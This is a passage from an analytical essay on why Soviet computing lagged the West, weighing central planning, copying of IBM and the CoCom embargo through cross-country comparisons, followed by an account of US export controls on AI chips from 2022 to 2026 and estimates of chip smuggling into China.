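Détente made contacts between Soviet and Western specialists more common in the 1970s, but according to Goodman only a fraction of the Soviet computing community took part. Even East European partners could not see much of what Soviet engineers were doing, including some of the work on Ryad.

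Nobody has worked out how many years this isolation set Soviet computing back. It probably harmed software and the use of computers more than the embargo did, because CoCom never managed to keep those skills out. Ryad's programmers could have acquired the experience they lacked by working abroad. The two kinds of isolation also reinforced each other, since unreliable Western supply gave Moscow one more reason to prefer self-sufficiency. Cappiello (2010), a history thesis on Western controls and Soviet technology policy in the 1960s, argues that changes in the controls produced changes in Soviet policy, and that together they widened the gap far more than anyone had expected.

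### If Western companies had been free to sell

OTA asked officials and executives in West Germany, France and Japan whether anything would change if CoCom disappeared. They generally answered "yes, but not much". They expected their governments to keep national controls on weapons and to loosen those on industrial goods. But the Soviet Union had few exports that Western customers wanted, so it could not have paid for much more. An executive whose firm had received a Soviet offer to build a computer in Sverdlovsk said that, even without CoCom, the bureaucracy and the difficulty of installing machines in the provinces would have put him off.

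These witnesses had a stake in the answer, since their companies and governments wanted fewer controls. But the shortage of foreign currency was real, and it had helped rule out buying British or West German computer licences in 1969.

Office equipment gives some idea of how freer trade might have gone. The American company Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. Merton presents this as a failure to use imported machines, and many of the copiers did stand idle. But 4,000 was very few for such a large country, so a shortage of copiers may also explain some of the hand copying.

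Legal trade in computers could at least have helped some users. Western machines came with reliable disks, printers and software, which Soviet customers lacked most, and a research institute or airline could have used one without waiting for Soviet industry to catch up. Free trade would therefore probably have narrowed the gap in computer use at favoured sites much more than the gap in production.

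### Chip-making equipment

The embargo seems to have been tighter on chipmaking equipment than on computers. Members regularly approved exceptions for computers, while the Soviet Union depended heavily on smuggling for semiconductor equipment. In 1971, CIA analysts already saw the controls holding back mass production. But OTA reported that France had sold semiconductor technology to Poland and that this had probably already helped Soviet manufacturers. Companies based in the United States and West Germany also helped equip the most advanced Soviet chip plant, according to Lind and Mastanduno.

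American agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet lag in chip-making was shrinking, so it is unclear whether the tighter control slowed Soviet progress. The Department of Defense claimed that smuggled equipment had halved the lag. If so, the lack of that equipment had been holding Soviet chip-making back by several years. The CIA's comparisons of microprocessors suggest that the lag hardly changed, which would mean the equipment helped Soviet plants only to keep pace. Even then the embargo could have mattered, because the lag might have grown without the imports.

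The poor output of the memory factory in Yerevan had shown that equipment alone was not enough. A chip plant also needed pure chemicals, spare parts and trained technicians. Western manufacturers got these from a network of suppliers across several countries, which Soviet buyers could not join by smuggling machines one at a time.

### How a leaky embargo can still cause delay

An embargo that fails to stop most shipments can still delay a factory, because a production line needs all its machines at once. Suppose that a chip line needs ten kinds of imported machine, that smugglers have an 80 per cent chance of delivering each one in a given year, and that they retry any failed deliveries the next year. A customer who wants a single computer has an 80 per cent chance of getting it in the first year. The chance that all ten machines arrive in that year is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11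 per cent. It rises to 66 per cent by the end of the second year and 92 per cent by the end of the third.

These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that each delivery succeeds or fails independently and that the Soviet Union cannot make any of the ten machines itself. It still shows how the same rate of leakage could be a nuisance to a computer user and a serious obstacle to a chip maker. When a new generation of chips appears every two or three years, a two-year wait for equipment lasts most of a generation.

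Smuggled equipment also cost more and worked less well. Buyers had to pay middlemen and often got no installation, spare parts or repairs from the manufacturer. Toshiba's customer in Leningrad got software updates, but only because the supplier was a willing partner.

The 1962 embargo on steel pipe gives a rough idea of how long a partial embargo can delay a project. The United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union wide steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany complied, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not. According to OTA, the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year, and it prompted the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe-making. Chips were a harder case for Soviet industry, which could learn to roll steel pipe much more easily than to build the machines for making integrated circuits.

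Buyers could shorten the wait by trying several routes at once, so some of the duplicate requests that Galeev and Sastry found in the archives may have been insurance and not simply waste.

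## Separating the causes by comparing countries and industries

The Soviet Union completed all its computers under both central planning and the embargo, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Central planning was older than the first Soviet computer, CoCom began work almost two years before Lebedev's team finished the MESM, and the Soviet bloc chose to follow IBM while both were in force. The dates of Soviet machines fit about equally well with planning or the embargo as the cause of most of the lag.

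Soviet mainframes were subject to planning and the embargo before Ryad, and to all three causes afterwards. These are only two of the eight possible combinations of causes, and other countries and industries supply some of the others. A cause was not necessary for a lag if a country fell behind without it, and not sufficient if a country kept up despite it. These comparisons are rough, because no two countries or industries differed in only one respect.

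Changes in American export policy are the nearest thing to an experiment within the Soviet case. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, point out that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, yet the gap did not close. They attribute this mostly to poor absorption, meaning that the Soviet Union struggled to put acquired technology into production and improve on it. The mainframe lag held at seven to eight years through the 1970s, so the controls on finished computers probably did not determine its length. But the United States relaxed its controls on chip-making equipment much less. Ryad-2 also took about six years to get from design to production, so some benefits of the looser policy could have arrived only as it ended.

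### Rockets and nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union also built nuclear weapons and long-range missiles under central planning, and did far better with them than with computers. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. In 1957 it flew the first intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite. The first bomb copied an American design that spies had supplied, and the first long-range missile copied the German V-2.

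Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, uses memoirs and Moscow archives to trace the Soviet missile programme. In September 1944 Soviet troops overran a German proving ground in Poland and sent pieces of the V-2 to Moscow. The V-2 was 15 or 20 times as powerful as the largest liquid-fuelled rocket that Soviet engineers had built. In late 1947 Soviet engineers launched eleven German V-2s, and five reached the target. A year later they launched twelve of their own version, the R-1, and seven reached it. In mid-1949, less than five years after the proving ground was captured, they successfully tested the R-2, which had a range of 600 kilometres against the V-2's 240.

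The Soviet Union also brought back German rocket specialists and settled about 150 of them on an island in the upper Volga. Soviet officials kept them away from the main programme, and the chief Soviet designer, Sergei Korolev, did not want their help. Harrison concludes that the specialists were the least valuable of the German assets, that the captured missiles and documents were more valuable, and that the knowledge that such a big missile could work was the most valuable. Soviet engineers could use that knowledge because they already had years of experience with smaller rockets.

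Planning had not always served rocketry well. In 1938 the security police arrested Korolev, and officials suspended work on his rocket plane. Soviet weapons research normally relied on rival design bureaux competing to supply one demanding customer, the armed forces. Harrison thinks this system failed when a project was too expensive for rivals to pursue in parallel, or when the police settled disputes between them. Parallel missile programmes were still too expensive after the war, but rival designs were less necessary because designers knew from the V-2 what to build.

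A missile programme of this kind has one customer, a single goal that a test can confirm, and a product that only a few specialists need to use. Goodman wrote that spreading computers through a large economy "is not like building army tanks." A computer industry has to serve thousands of customers who want different things, many of them without technical training, and bring out better products every few years because the parts keep improving.

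In *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND report on Soviet technology policy, Gustafson (1981) proposes judging a country by whether it can absorb imported technology, spread it beyond one or two showcase sites, and build on it to make further advances. A missile programme can succeed at one or two sites, whereas most of the work in computing is spreading the technology to other sites.

Alexander (1990), in *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition*, another RAND report, gives four reasons why Soviet weapons industries succeeded: they received plenty of resources, they had first call on supplies when deliveries fell short, the Ministry of Defence could refuse bad products, and weapons designers had learned to work around the economy's weaknesses.

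Priority access to supplies helps only while few projects have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one chip in 50 from a factory is good enough for a missile. A missile programme that needs 10,000 good chips can pick them out of 500,000. A computer industry that needs 10 million would have to sort through 500 million, so it has to improve the factory instead.

The right to refuse bad products also mattered. The Ministry of the Radio Industry was a defence ministry, but its civilian customers lacked this right and got poor service. But a powerful customer was not enough either. Lebedev's institute designed the Elbrus computers with missile defence in mind, and the Elbrus-1 still took more than ten years to reach series production. Unlike the missiles of the 1940s, it depended on new chips.

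Soviet leaders hoped the defence industry's methods would work elsewhere. For 25 years, according to Alexander, they transferred its managers and practices to civilian industry, which remained largely inferior. He also thought the campaigns that had produced nuclear weapons and long-range rockets could not be repeated for microelectronics. Weapons designers had relied on slowly changing technology and a stable set of suppliers. By 1990 their weapons had serious faults in electronics, sensors and computers. The defence industry's advantage shrank as weapons came to depend on the same chips as civilian products.

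This comparison is limited because the bomb and the R-1 came before CoCom, and because Soviet computing never had a windfall like the captured missiles. The success of the weapons programmes also hurt the rest of the economy. *The Politburo's Holy of Holies*, a study of the defence industry, notes that the country kept military spending at a wartime level through four decades of peace. The best engineers and parts went to weapons, so the missiles partly caused the computer lag. The contrast was familiar to the CIA (1978), which invited five outside specialists to dinner to discuss why Soviet science and technology lagged in nearly every field despite massive investment, though less in the military sector.

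### Copying IBM in market economies

Companies in market economies also copied IBM. IBM announced the System/360 in 1964, and the American electronics company RCA was the first to adopt its architecture. RCA's compatible Spectra 70 series was on the market in late 1965, with more advanced circuits than IBM's. A skilled manufacturer with good suppliers could therefore copy the architecture in a year or two. The Soviet bloc's equivalent went into production in 1972.

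RCA still failed, and left the computer business in 1971 after IBM brought out the System/370. Usselman (1993), in *IBM and its Imitators*, suggests that RCA had little experience of selling complicated products to businesspeople who were not engineers. Many observers expected its skill in making components to be an advantage, but that skill was mostly with vacuum tubes and may even have hurt it. Usselman calls these conclusions speculative because he knew of no detailed study of RCA's computer production. If he is right, RCA was weak in marketing and service, as Soviet manufacturers were. But RCA's customers, unlike Soviet ones, could go elsewhere, so the company had to leave the market.

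Other copiers did much better. Gene Amdahl, a chief designer of the System/360, left IBM in 1970 and founded a company to build faster machines that ran IBM's software. It partnered with Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics manufacturer, and delivered its first machine in 1975, about three years before the main Soviet equivalents of the System/370 were ready. The Amdahl computer was faster than IBM's largest model. Fujitsu and its Japanese rival Hitachi also sold their own compatible machines. Goodman called the Japanese the most successful users of this strategy. Compatibility helped them because customers could leave IBM without rewriting their programs.

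Japanese companies also sought information that was not in published manuals. In 1982 the FBI arrested Hitachi employees who were trying to buy stolen IBM documents, and the company pleaded guilty the next year. Hitachi and the Ryad designers got information by similar methods but used it very differently. Hitachi could also buy foreign chip-making equipment openly, and it had competitors at home.

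### State support in Britain, France and Japan

Britain started close to the United States in computing. Its engineers had a stored-program computer running in 1949, and a new public body, the National Research and Development Corporation, was responsible for turning publicly funded inventions into products. But the corporation had little money and required companies to repay it and hand over any patents from the projects it supported. According to Usselman, its director had one significant success in ten years, persuading the government to buy ten computers.

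After IBM announced the System/360, the British government encouraged a series of mergers that ended in 1968 with a government-favoured "national champion", International Computers Limited (ICL). ICL was supposed to do everything IBM did, but it had to combine several companies' skills almost overnight, while IBM had built up its own over decades. ICL's products repeatedly disappointed. Usselman also blames weak demand, since British businesses bought less data-processing equipment per head than American ones. In 1965 the economist Christopher Freeman had advised the government to create demand instead, by building a national network and supporting computers in education.

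France faced some export controls. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to sell it large computers for its nuclear weapons programme, which helped prompt the French government to launch the Plan Calcul in 1966. The plan merged smaller companies into a national champion called CII. The refusal gave the government a reason to build a computer industry, but French companies still did not have enough customers. In 1976 the government merged CII with a company partly owned by the American manufacturer Honeywell.

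Japan had no industry making accounting machines before the war, and its companies were behind British and American ones in the 1950s. In 1960 its government let IBM make computers in Japan in exchange for the right to license IBM's technology. It raised the import duty on computers to 25 per cent and told public bodies to buy Japanese machines. Japanese companies' share of the home market rose from 18 per cent in 1961 to 54 per cent in 1966. Duties and purchasing rules could produce such a rise even if the machines were poor, so the sales of Fujitsu's technology in the United States in the 1970s are better evidence that Japan had caught up.

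The Japanese government also founded a leasing company, which bought computers from manufacturers and rented them to businesses. Cheap government loans to the company let customers afford machines sooner. But if a customer returned a machine, the manufacturer had to buy it back at its remaining book value. Manufacturers therefore faced less risk but were still penalised when customers were unhappy, unlike Soviet manufacturers under the soft budget constraint. The trade ministry had wanted to use the leasing company to direct research as well, but other computer users objected, and Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC went on competing.

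*Does Technology Policy Matter?*, Ergas's comparison of seven rich countries, helps to explain the difference. Ergas distinguishes mission-oriented policy, which puts large sums into a few national goals, from diffusion-oriented policy, which spreads technical skills across industry. In 1980 the most research-intensive branches received 95 per cent of public research funding for industry in Britain, 91 per cent in France and 21 per cent in Japan. The American share was 88 per cent, however, so concentration alone did not hold a country back. Ergas thinks the United States succeeded despite this concentration because it was large enough to pay for rival designs and many suppliers.

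Japan was less successful in software. *Soft Policies and Hard Competition* found that the trade ministry gave software companies the same kind of support that had worked in manufacturing, but no world-class independent software industry developed. Customers wanted programs made to order and used many different operating systems, so few programs could sell many copies.

### Differences inside the Soviet bloc

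East Germany and Hungary had the same planning system and faced the same embargo as the Soviet Union, but had more contact with the West. Goodman thought that some East European countries might have had more computing capability per head than the Soviet Union, and that this contact was one of the most important reasons. Hungary came closest to meeting its targets for Ryad peripherals, while the Soviet Union was perhaps the furthest from meeting its own. About a third of East German and Hungarian output went to the Soviet Union, filling gaps in what Soviet factories could supply.

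East Germany and Hungary differed from the Soviet Union in more than their contact with the West. East Germany had inherited part of an advanced industrial economy, and Hungary relaxed its planning system in 1968. Both may also have found it easier to coordinate suppliers because they were smaller. Even so, neither came close to the Western frontier, despite a great deal of espionage by East Germany. More openness seems to have improved the machines without removing the main obstacles.

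Bulgaria was an agricultural country with almost no heavy industry when the Communists took power in 1944, and it had the weakest technology of all the partners at the start of the Ryad project. Yet by the 1970s and 1980s it accounted for 47 per cent of the Eastern bloc's electronics exports, according to the Computer History Museum's *Cold War Computing*, a report of a lecture by the historian Victor Petrov on his book *Balkan Cyberia*. The bloc had assigned it the manufacture of disk and tape drives, according to the museum's *Dimitrov, Bisser oral history* (2005), an interview with a Bulgarian trade official.

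In his doctoral thesis, *A Cyber-Socialism at Home and Abroad*, Petrov criticises historians for ignoring the possibilities that the socialist market opened to small countries. Planning gave Bulgaria, a small newcomer, large and guaranteed demand, which markets often fail to provide. Bulgaria could then build specialised factories that its own customers could never have kept busy. Goodman suspected that it also had a good deal of Soviet help.

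Bulgaria's export share within the closed Soviet bloc is weak evidence of quality. Soviet customers relied on Bulgaria for disk units, and in 1984 the CIA still estimated that the Soviet Union was about ten years behind in high-performance disks. The guaranteed market gave Bulgaria volume but little pressure to improve, and its electronics industry collapsed after the bloc broke up. Japanese manufacturers also had a protected home market, but they competed with each other there and then had to sell abroad.

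### Russian chipmaking after 1991

Russia began dismantling central planning in 1992, and CoCom ended in 1994. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was much looser. Levin and colleagues note that its members report their sales of sensitive goods but each decides for itself what to sell. If planning and the embargo had been the only things holding back Soviet microelectronics, Russian factories should have started to catch up.

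Russian chip makers did not catch up after the Soviet Union collapsed. Mikron, the best-known chip maker in Zelenograd, bought a manufacturing process from the European company STMicroelectronics and began making 180-nanometre chips around 2007, about eight years after the leading manufacturers. Smaller numbers of nanometres indicate newer generations of the process. Mikron started making 90-nanometre chips around 2012, again about eight years late. Its neighbour Angstrem planned a newer plant with second-hand equipment from the American company AMD, but the company that ran the project went bankrupt in 2019. Russian firms that designed more advanced processors sent them to Taiwan for manufacture until the sanctions of 2022.

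Much else had changed. The economy shrank sharply in the 1990s, military orders dried up, and many engineers emigrated or took other work. Former suppliers and customers were now in different countries. A leading chip plant had come to cost billions of dollars, which a manufacturer could recover only by selling worldwide. Russia had abolished central planning but had not gained a market in which private investors backed competing suppliers and failed companies closed. The state remained an important owner, lender and customer. Russia's experience therefore shows that ending central planning was not enough to restore the industry, but not that planning had done little harm. A gap can outlast its causes, because a factory that is eight years behind earns too little to pay for the next generation of technology.

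Computer use recovered much faster than chip production, because offices could import personal computers, which had started to reach them under Gorbachev. The end of planning and of most controls helped computer users far more than it helped chip factories.

### The American lead as a rival explanation

Britain and France also lost ground to the United States, although neither had central planning or faced a general embargo. IBM's scale and the size of the American market could therefore explain the Soviet lag as well. IBM held about 85 per cent of the American computer market from the mid-1950s. Goodman wrote that in the late 1970s it was the main supplier to about two-thirds of general-purpose installations in the United States and half of those worldwide, and that it spent almost $1.4 billion a year on research and development.

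Large sales gave IBM an advantage because it had to pay for a design only once. *Fortune* called the System/360 a $5 billion gamble. Spread over the 35,000 machines that IBM had built by 1970, that is about $143,000 each. A rival that spent as much and sold a tenth as many would have to recover more than $1.4 million from each machine. Smaller companies could reduce this disadvantage by copying IBM's architecture, which spared them much of the cost of software.

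The US government was partly responsible for the scale of the American computer industry. According to Usselman, it mostly bought computing power instead of choosing a company to develop it. The armed services, the atomic laboratories and the aircraft manufacturers placed separate orders and knew what they wanted. IBM used what it learned from these customers to serve businesses as well. The Soviet armed forces were an equally demanding customer, but Soviet manufacturers had far fewer orders from businesses and little reason to seek them.

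Scale explains the fate of computer manufacturers outside the United States better than it explains the Soviet Union's particular difficulties. English Electric in Britain and Siemens in West Germany built versions of RCA's IBM-compatible design under licence, and both were selling them by the late 1960s, several years before the first Ryad. Both companies also faced IBM's lead, so that lead cannot explain why the Soviet machines came later still. The bloc's market was not small either, if Goodman was right to rank Soviet hardware output second in the world. The bloc's scale was much weaker in chips and small computers, where successful production depended on selling millions of units.

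### Weighing the causes

The table lists the cases. Several entries are simplified, because every government gave its computer industry some support and every follower borrowed some ideas.

| Case | Central planning | Copying | Embargo | Market | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers, 1951–67 | Yes | Ideas only | Yes | Few users, mostly military and scientific | Near the frontier in 1951, far behind by the mid-1960s |
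| Soviet mainframes, 1967–91 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large, but customers had little choice | Seven to eight years behind |
| Soviet bombs and missiles, 1945–57 | Yes, with top priority | Yes, at first | Partly | One powerful customer | Caught up, and led in missiles in 1957 |
| RCA, 1964–71 | No | Yes | No | Large, but mostly IBM's | Copied quickly, then left the business |
| Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi, 1970s | No | Yes | No | Large, with exports | Competed with IBM |
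| Britain and France, 1966–76 | No, but state-backed champions | Partly | Almost none | Medium, open to IBM | Manufacturers struggled, users bought American |
| East Germany and Hungary, 1970s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small, plus exports to the bloc | Often ahead of Soviet work, behind the West |
| Bulgarian disk drives, 1970s and 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes | The whole bloc, guaranteed | High output, dated products |
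| Russian chips, 1992–2022 | No | Bought foreign processes | Loose until 2014 | Small, open to imports | No recovery |

Copying is the weakest of the three explanations. Soviet computers had already fallen behind before Ryad, and Japanese companies caught up even though they also copied.

Central planning was probably enough by itself to cause a serious lag in products that, like general-purpose computers, must spread to thousands of ordinary customers. It did not hold back every technology, as the missiles show, but every centrally planned country in these comparisons lagged in general-purpose computing, including those with the most Western contact. British and French manufacturers also fell behind, without central planning, but businesses there could turn to IBM, so planning explains the lag in use better than any of the other causes. The centrally planned countries were all under the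 embargo too, so the comparison cannot prove that planning alone was enough.

The embargo is the hardest cause to isolate. British and French manufacturers fell behind without one. But no planned economy in the table could buy Western chip-making equipment freely, and no market economy went without it for decades, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the embargo from that of planning. The best available evidence is that relaxing the embargo in the 1970s did not shorten the mainframe lag, while the Soviet Union relied heavily on smuggled chip-making equipment. This suggests that the embargo did more harm in chips than in complete computers.

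The causes also made each other worse. In a market economy, companies that could not import a machine might have profited by building one, though the French experience shows that they could also have failed. Soviet factories had little to gain from filling such a gap. Without the embargo, Soviet planners could have made up for their factories' weaknesses by buying more reliable disks and chip-making equipment abroad, as far as their foreign currency allowed.

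Judging by how quickly RCA copied the System/360, copying itself explains only about two of the seven years by which Ryad trailed it. Late decisions, slow factories and poor circuits account for the other five or so. The lag barely changed when the controls loosened, so planning probably explains more of those five years than the embargo does. The comparisons do not support a more exact division.

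## Export controls on AI chips and what has happened under them

The United States restricts exports of AI chips mainly under its own law. It has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chip-making machines, but no committee like CoCom votes on each sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and grants or refuses licences. The controls are aimed mainly at China.

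Under the bureau's foreign direct product rules, a chip made abroad falls under American law if the factory used certain American software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip plant uses such tools, so a Taiwanese manufacturer may need an American licence to sell a chip to a Chinese customer.

### How an AI chip is made

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs many simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The companies that sell accelerators rarely manufacture them. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips with specialised software, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and other companies supply the memory.

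| Stage | Main suppliers | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Domestic tools cover part of the work |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with Nikon (Japan) in older types | Many older ASML machines, none of the newest type |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | SMIC, several years behind TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Production growing from a small base |
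| Accelerators | Nvidia, AMD and Google (US) | Huawei's Ascend series and smaller rivals |

A chokepoint is an input made by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. The tightest chokepoint for AI chips is lithography, which projects a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer. ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres. A factory can draw finer lines with these older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure costs money and adds a chance of defects. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes its most advanced chips this way because ASML has never had permission to ship an EUV machine to China.

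High-bandwidth memory is the other bottleneck, and three companies make nearly all of it. It consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and accelerators need it because AI models move so much data.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 the bureau restricted both finished AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. The chip rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections between chips.

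A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to these chips too. The new test ignored connection speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is almost 16,000, against a threshold of 4,800 for the strictest control. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a much lower TPP but fast memory.

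In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment. Two more rules followed in the last days of the Biden administration. The first, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, required chip factories to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. TSMC had recently discovered that chips it made for an intermediary had ended up in Huawei's accelerators.

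The second was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies in the first, China and other embargoed countries in the third, and everyone else in the second. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule set a quota per country of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances.

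In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left exporters unsure which earlier requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) resolved part of this uncertainty by confirming that companies still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any business with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that business operated. The trade-law note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that this requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce the rule did not affect it.

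### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

President Trump next agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded the current Blackwell chips, but IFP, an American policy institute, found it was far from obsolete. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips, and developers had typically used each generation of chips for frontier training for about four years.

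The Bureau of Industry and Security put the change into regulation in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse licences for China. Under the new policy, they would judge each application on its merits if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but the flagship Blackwell chips do not.

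The relaxation was narrow. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), officials would still refuse by default if the chips came from a third country or the buyer was a Chinese company's operation outside China. The rule also limited a chip maker's shipments of a product to China to half the volume it shipped to American customers, and required buyers to screen their own users so that unauthorised parties could not use the chips remotely. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, which let the government collect a 25 per cent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

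Beijing also restricted the trade. By July 2026 Washington had licensed more Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August the Chinese government let the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent take some H200s under its own import licences. The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that these were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

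Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). So legal sales of Nvidia's better chips lasted only a few months, and both governments helped keep them small.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026; RIN 0694-AK50). It took effect on 19 November, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau credited the drafting to the Treasury and the National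 Security Council.

The rule is mainly meant to limit the renting of chips. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the earlier policy to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. The bureau repeated this view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

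Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company from a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under arms embargo, which includes China. A company counts as being from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The bureau will decide on applications case by case.

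Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. At the Diffusion Rule's rate of 50,000 high-end chips to 790 million TPP, that is about 760 chips. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 of them and intends to rent 500 to a Chinese company. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the seller needs no licence under this part of the rule. If the data centre intends to rent out 1,000, the total is 15.8 million and the seller does need one. Splitting the 1,000 chips between two sites would not remove the need for a licence if the sites were networked to work as a unit, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres.

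A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs its own licence if it later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already doing this when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user, are exempt.

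The rule covers data centres "wherever located" and applies according to where the customer has its headquarters. The bureau already restricted chip sales to China itself, so the new provision is aimed at data centres in other countries. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) instead describes restrictions on sales to data centres in arms-embargoed nations. The rule requires licences, which the bureau may grant, and does not cover recommender systems. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, overstates it in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) when he writes that it prohibits China from renting large quantities of restricted chips. The requirement also seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because it applies to exports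 and to transfers abroad.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The bureau can add countries, and it threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

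The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a processor is not a restricted AI chip when its designer comes from a country that needs a licence, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster adds that the bureau made "contestable" statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, so operators could face disputes over them too.

McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026. The act would bar sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. He also expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of all ASML's immersion lithography machines to China.

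### Smuggled and rented chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged it. There is no official count of smuggled chips. The published estimates start from different evidence, and most use the H100-equivalent as their unit. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, defines it as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. The unit leaves out memory and connections, so it overstates the performance of a chip that has a high peak speed but can't get data fast enough to reach it.

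In an early estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model and concluded that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That would have been about 10 per cent of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

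*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, covers a longer period and gives a higher estimate. It first added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimated a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China. The lower bound is fairly solid because it is close to the documented total. The median depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which is much harder to judge.

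China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reads the gap as a sign of smuggling. Smugglers have a reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but much less reason to hide the goods from Chinese ones. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, so the gap suggests smuggling but cannot prove how many chips crossed.

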